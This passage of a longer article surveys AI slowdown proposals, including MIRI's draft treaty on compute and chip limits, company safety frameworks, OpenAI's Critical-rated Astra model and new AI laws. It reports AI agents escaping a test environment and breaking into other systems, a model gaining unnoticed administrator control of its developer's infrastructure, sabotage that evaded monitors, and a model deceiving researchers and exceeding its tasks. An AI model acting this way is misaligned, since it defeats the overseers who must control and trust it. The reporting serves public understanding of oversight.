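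| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ operations | Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² operations | Training above this level needs approval in advance |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Owners must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times the Strict Threshold. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues, who call their numbers best guesses, would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training it.

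A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would first give the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the run used only methods from an approved list, and both would have to approve it in writing. The technical body could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

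Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the chip limit, move it to a declared facility if necessary and enter it in a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Governments would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

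The chip limit supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed, with numbers in an 8-bit format, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, could therefore break the lower training limit, but breaking the upper one would be impractical.

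New chips would be easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Countries outside the treaty would normally not be able to buy any.

### Checking what the chips are doing

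An operator could still train a forbidden model in a registered data centre, so inspectors would also have to check how the centre was used. The draft suggests cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on slow connections between chips. People could still use existing chatbots. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

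Limits on computation weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which takes a week on 16 chips, could produce a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ operations today.

For this reason the draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest, including teaching and publishing it. Medical software, self-driving cars and other specialised uses would remain legal. Joy had wanted people to give up certain kinds of knowledge but never listed them. MIRI does list categories, but they are hard to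 apply because a better way of training a medical model may also be a better way of training a general one.

MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the forbidden research, so investigators could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. If a state broke the rules, or refused to join and pursued superintelligence anyway, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Keeping chips in known places would make them easier to disable.

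The restrictions would last until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. MIRI thinks this could take decades.

### Where chips could hide

Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The legal limit of 16 is far below the size they are confident could be detected.

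At the speed assumed above, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations in less than 12 days. A run a hundred times larger would take them more than three years, but 5,000 chips could finish it in about eight months. The treaty would probably stop openly run projects with enormous data centres, but it offers less protection against a government that hides a few thousand chips and has plenty of time, especially if it continues the forbidden research.

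Disputes between the two leading powers would be harder still. The executive council approves surprise inspections, and every new decision it makes needs consensus, so under that wording the United States or China could hold up an inspection of its own sites. MIRI answers that each country would keep using its own intelligence services and would not have to trust the technical body alone. Those services might detect a violation, but the country that found it would then have to decide alone whether to attack the data centres of a nuclear power.

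### The arguments of 2001, reconsidered

Some of Yudkowsky's reasons in 2001 for thinking that people could not relinquish AI have since become much weaker. He thought a law on Friendly AI would be unenforceable because no inspector could verify a machine's intentions. The inspectors MIRI proposes would count chips and operations instead. He also expected better computers to let ever smaller groups build AI, but the leading systems came to need thousands of specialised chips, which a few factories make. MIRI concedes that this may not last, and that some other approach to AI might need far less hardware.

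He had also argued that delay would make AI more dangerous, because cheaper computing power lets people succeed with less understanding. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose raised a similar objection to a pause. If hardware kept improving in the meantime, developers could make a sudden leap once the pause ended. The draft deals with this by restricting research on faster chips and allowing the council to cap the number produced each year. Belrose also argued that researchers learn about alignment by working on advanced systems. Under MIRI's treaty they could study existing models but not better ones, so they might spend decades on machines unlike those that worried them.

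Yudkowsky's objection that humanity cannot act as one person is largely unanswered. MIRI now relies on two governments to bring in the others, which is easier than persuading everyone at once, but it admits that neither was sufficiently concerned in 2025. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The draft borrows much from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. A similar record would fall short of MIRI's own standard, which is that nobody may build a superintelligence "even once".

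Yudkowsky's old calculation now supports the opposite policy, because MIRI has changed its estimate of the alternative to a ban. In his invented figures, a ban that would probably fail left an 85.5 per cent risk of extinction, against 20 per cent for a careful project. If the careful project's risk is instead 95 per cent, the ban is safer. Someone who thinks present companies have a good chance of developing AI safely will still worry that a failed ban would leave the technology to be developed by less careful people.

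Scher and colleagues also reply to the charge that their system would help authoritarian governments. They accept that officials could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that if a private company had an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people would control it. This reply is better suited to readers who doubt the book their colleagues wrote, because if nobody can make a superintelligence obedient, those few people would not control it either.

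### Foresight backs defence

Foresight took a different course. It dropped "Nanotech" from its name in 2009, and the April 2006 draft is the latest known version of its guidelines. Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, who had both attended the Monterey workshop in 1999, wrote *Gaming the Future* (2022) with Allison Duettmann, now Foresight's chief executive. They argued for secure computers and voluntary cooperation among many people and AI systems, and distrusted plans that put one authority or one machine in charge.

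Foresight now gives AI safety grants for work on computer security, how AI systems behave when they interact, AI tools for research and forecasting, and devices that connect brains to computers. It also runs centres in San Francisco and Berlin for people using AI in science and safety. Its other programmes cover biotechnology and longevity, neurotechnology, space, and what it calls "existential hope", the study of futures worth aiming for. It still awards annual prizes for nanotechnology, and offers $250,000 for a working robotic arm and a simple calculating device, both at the nanoscale.

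These grants are a form of selective support, the policy the Singularity Institute once favoured. A small organisation can pay for better computer security without waiting for a treaty, and the work is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. Scher and colleagues doubt that such work is enough. They expect at least one new weapon, possibly biological or based on advanced nanotechnology, to be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may be ahead for a time. Foresight's drafters faced the same uncertainty about replicators in 1999 and also chose to rely on defence.

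### Six months, or until it is safe

MIRI's proposal is the most detailed of many calls to stop or slow AI. The best-known asked for less and attracted far more support.

| Date | Call | What it asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Musk |
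| May 2023 | Statement from the Center for AI Safety | That the risk of extinction from AI become a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Tens of thousands of people, including Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon |
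| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | US government help in building the means to slow AI development if necessary | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies within a week |
| September 2026 | Amodei's essay | Outside evaluators inside companies, followed by coordination between companies and governments | Written by Amodei alone; Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support |

The March 2023 letter was the only one to set a date and a technical limit. The limit was GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not quickly agree to a pause that outsiders could verify. No leading company paused. Musk, who had signed, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

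The May 2023 statement was a single sentence that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask anyone to stop developing AI, which helps explain how the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it while competing to build more capable systems. Their signatures made it harder to dismiss the danger as an outsiders' fantasy, although critics suspected the companies also liked the publicity.

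The 2025 statement went further than a pause by calling for a prohibition with no fixed end. Its supporters included AI researchers, Prince Harry and Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. It did not specify how to define superintelligence or detect an attempt to build it. MIRI wrote its draft treaty partly to show what such a prohibition could look like.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can prepare. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard problem in game theory. Here, each company might prefer that they all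 slow down, but it gains customers by going faster whatever its rivals do.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list made on the first day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 2 August, according to Willison (2026), there were 1,324, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

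The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that preparing for a slowdown was still worthwhile, because otherwise companies and governments would later be unable to coordinate or would have to use much worse methods. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, which committed it to little because the letter set no level of danger at which the slowdown would begin. But the people who signed knew the technology and had money and careers at stake, so their concern is better evidence than a celebrity's signature.

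Anthropic had taken a similar position in June. BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work. Anthropic added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. Foresight had made nearly the same objection to a ban on nanotechnology 26 years earlier.

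### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down now, no longer just "if necessary" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that since about the summer AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster. Good had described this process in 1965. His second reason was the attack by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

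He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. That year's models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, and he compared studying alignment in them to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

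His first step was to let outside evaluators work inside each company, as bank supervisors sometimes do. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, they would have desks, badges, company laptops and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that features that only looked right could fool an inspector. People who watch the work every day should be harder to fool. Anthropic committed to this step at once.

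The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third step was an agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent that it could be verified.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". MIRI wants to stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as alignment takes, whereas Amodei wants to continue at a speed that lets safety work keep up. If alignment needs a year or two of extra effort, his plan gets most of the benefit of a halt while giving up much less. His plan only postpones the disaster if alignment needs decades, unless companies under commercial pressure recognise this and stop.

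### Rivals, critics and presidents

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but wanted AI's benefits to spread faster, and warned against leaving control to a few organisations. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised Trump on AI, questioned Amodei's motives.

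Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A limit on the rate of progress would help whichever company was ahead when the limit began. That is a good reason for somebody other than the leading companies to set it, even if Amodei is right about the danger.

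Trump refused. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that the president dismissed the idea as a gift to China and later called it a "sick conspiracy". On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. These reactions came two months after the employees had asked Washington to prepare for a slowdown.

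### What people tell pollsters

Americans were more willing than their president to slow AI development. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That autumn the Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proved safe, or should ever develop it, and only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation.

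The institute that paid for the second poll was campaigning for a prohibition, so the results deserve some caution, but Gallup found a similar preference with a different question. Neither pollster asked whether people would accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, a ban on some university research, or the risk of conflict with a country that refused to stop. People who favour a policy in a poll also may not base their vote on it.

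## Company safety thresholds and AI laws: 2023 to 2026

Several years before Amodei called for a slower pace, the leading AI companies published rules about when to slow down or stop. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, state which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States later made parts of them compulsory.

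### How a framework works

A company names a capability that could do great harm, sets the level at which it would be dangerous, and tests whether each new model has reached that level. If a model has, the company must apply the safeguards attached to the level. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

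OpenAI sets two levels for each capability. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), also had Low and Medium levels. A critic writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* regretted their loss because they had helped people compare models that were not yet dangerous.

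OpenAI first tests a model with automated exercises. If the model scores above a preset mark, experts may examine it more closely. OpenAI treats the results as the minimum the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's executives, who make the decision. A committee of the board oversees them.

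The company therefore writes the rule, runs the test and judges the result. It must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework does not specify how sure it has to be. For this reason, the blog ailabwatch concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment", although it found the document clearer than the first version.

### The Seoul commitments

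In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held a summit on AI in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included American, European, Chinese, Korean and Emirati firms. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

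This was the strongest promise that rival AI companies had made together, but each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could punish a company for breaking the promise. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious.

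Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing the pledge. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the best models. Tests were also less conclusive than Anthropic had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a hostile government, might be impossible without a government's help. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals that people could use to measure its progress.

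Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only when stopping requires a sacrifice, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise just as that time approached. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change showed methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment causing alarm.

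Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable for one company, but it fails if every company adopts it. If two developers are level and each will stop only if it is clearly ahead, neither will stop, however dangerous their models become. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not control, whatever its rivals did.

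OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more careful than the rival.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

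OpenAI was the first company that had to apply its rules for the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level in cybersecurity.

A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

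OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, in which a model must write attacks on known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had reported before. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

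On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. The definition refers to "many" systems, but the published results cover only one browser and one operating system in detail, so OpenAI relied on judgement as well as scores and chose the more cautious classification.

### What the framework required

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document, which mostly dated from 2023.

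OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, for the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI slowed its work partly because of Astra and partly because laboratories' AI agents had reached outside systems without permission that year.

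OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally classed Astra as Critical. If the duty to halt begins only with the formal decision, a company can avoid halting by preparing its safeguards before it makes that decision. This would be harmless if the safeguards worked, but OpenAI also set the standard for Critical safeguards. Outsiders could confirm that it had delayed some work but could not tell whether it had delayed enough.

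### The safeguards on release day

OpenAI released Astra to selected customers on 3 September, under the name GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had to guard against people using the model for attacks and against the model itself acting without permission. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version had gained administrator-level control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during testing, and that staff did not notice immediately.

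OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly when people try to misuse it. The model withstood 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once, and if ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 59 per cent. This calculation is a reason not to rely on refusals alone, but it does not estimate the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and separate programs also scan conversations and block dangerous answers.

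The company also reserved Astra's most dangerous abilities for vetted security specialists. In the system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, OpenAI reports that under the standard settings Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved demonstrating an attack on a flaw, compared with 92 per cent under the specialists' access. Four private firms looked for ways round the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

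Automated monitors check the model's written reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computation it was checking. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the internal monitors. It was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions without being told to, though the tests may not reflect how it behaves elsewhere.

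American officials reviewed Astra under a voluntary scheme and, according to Sam Altman, requested no changes to its safeguards. In November OpenAI released a second model that it classed as Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes it as a specialist model for finding and exploiting flaws, initially available only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's framework therefore allows the company to release Critical models, but requires stronger safeguards for them.

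### A second halt and a shelved release

In September OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site ITHome. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes a milder explanation from OpenAI, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

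OpenAI's decision to give up a finished product while competing with Anthropic for business customers is the best evidence that self-regulation can restrain a company. It is weaker evidence for thresholds, because OpenAI cited the model's behaviour and did not mention a new level of capability. The restraint was also brief. The two training pauses totalled 25 days, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, after cutting off internet access for models in training.

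The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic first responded to the August pause by pointing to a 186-page risk report and arguing that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. But by the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In November OpenAI began hosting the outside evaluators that Altman had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first. They work in a secure area on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This partly answers the objection that a company judges itself, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

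### Four sets of binding rules

The new laws mostly apply to the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. The European Union and the American states identify these companies partly by the number of operations used to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers, defined in much the same way as in California |
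| What it demands | Technical documents and a copyright policy from all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the most capable models | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; protect whistle-blowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
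| Who enforces it | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

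Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure aimed at developers of the most capable models. Other California laws that took effect in January 2026 cover narrower subjects. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

The European law has the largest penalties. A company with $20 billion of annual revenue could face a fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand access to a model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that helps them show compliance. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. In 2026 the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, until December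 2027 or August 2028.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe much more broadly than OpenAI does, as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own rules, so its main effect is to make a voluntary promise enforceable. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

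OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before the company makes large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that in February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. A court would have to decide what the framework required before it could decide whether OpenAI had followed it.

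A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties. It explains that the older Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires and use different definitions of catastrophic risk. Keeping the two apart lets OpenAI set itself stricter standards, but may also make those standards harder for a regulator to enforce.

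The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal state laws, but lawsuits could delay or weaken them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after dismissing calls for guardrails, Trump signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

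The accord covers Nvidia, a chipmaker that would fall outside a law on large AI developers unless it trained a large model itself. An outside auditor would also improve on SB 53, which does not require one. But a company that ignores the accord risks only its reputation and the president's displeasure. California can fine a company for breaking the framework it has published, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. The earlier voluntary commitments to the White House are not an encouraging precedent, because Wang and her colleagues could find public evidence for little more than half of what the companies had promised.

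### Which links to the early groups are documented

The best-documented links are between the Singularity Institute and the companies. The institute helped to start the commercial AI race, which it now wants governments to stop. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the institute's annual conference in 2010. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who had given money to the institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

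The frameworks also have a documented connection to MIRI through Paul Christiano, who wrote a 2013 paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky and two others at the institute. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team became METR. Anthropic credited that team with the idea of a responsible scaling policy. These personal connections do not show that anybody took the policy from the institute's 2001 guidelines. In Europe, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, lobbied for the AI Act to cover general-purpose systems, which the Commission's first draft had not addressed.

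Recent AI safety measures are linked to the work of Foresight and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology mainly by resemblance. OpenAI gives vetted customers abilities that others cannot use, much as Foresight wanted to limit the most dangerous tools to responsible users. OpenAI has also built a control room that, according to ITHome, can halt its research models within 35 seconds of an order. Foresight's broadcast devices would similarly stop when a signal stopped. Yudkowsky's counter was meant to stop an AI that improved itself too quickly, and a model reaches one of OpenAI's Critical thresholds if it makes AI research advance five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. No known citation connects these measures with the earlier proposals, and OpenAI's framework credits Anthropic and Meta for some of its features.

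The resemblance comes partly from a common source. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the American biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the germs it handles. The NIH had used the same principle in its 1976 rules on recombinant DNA, which Foresight took as its model in 1999.
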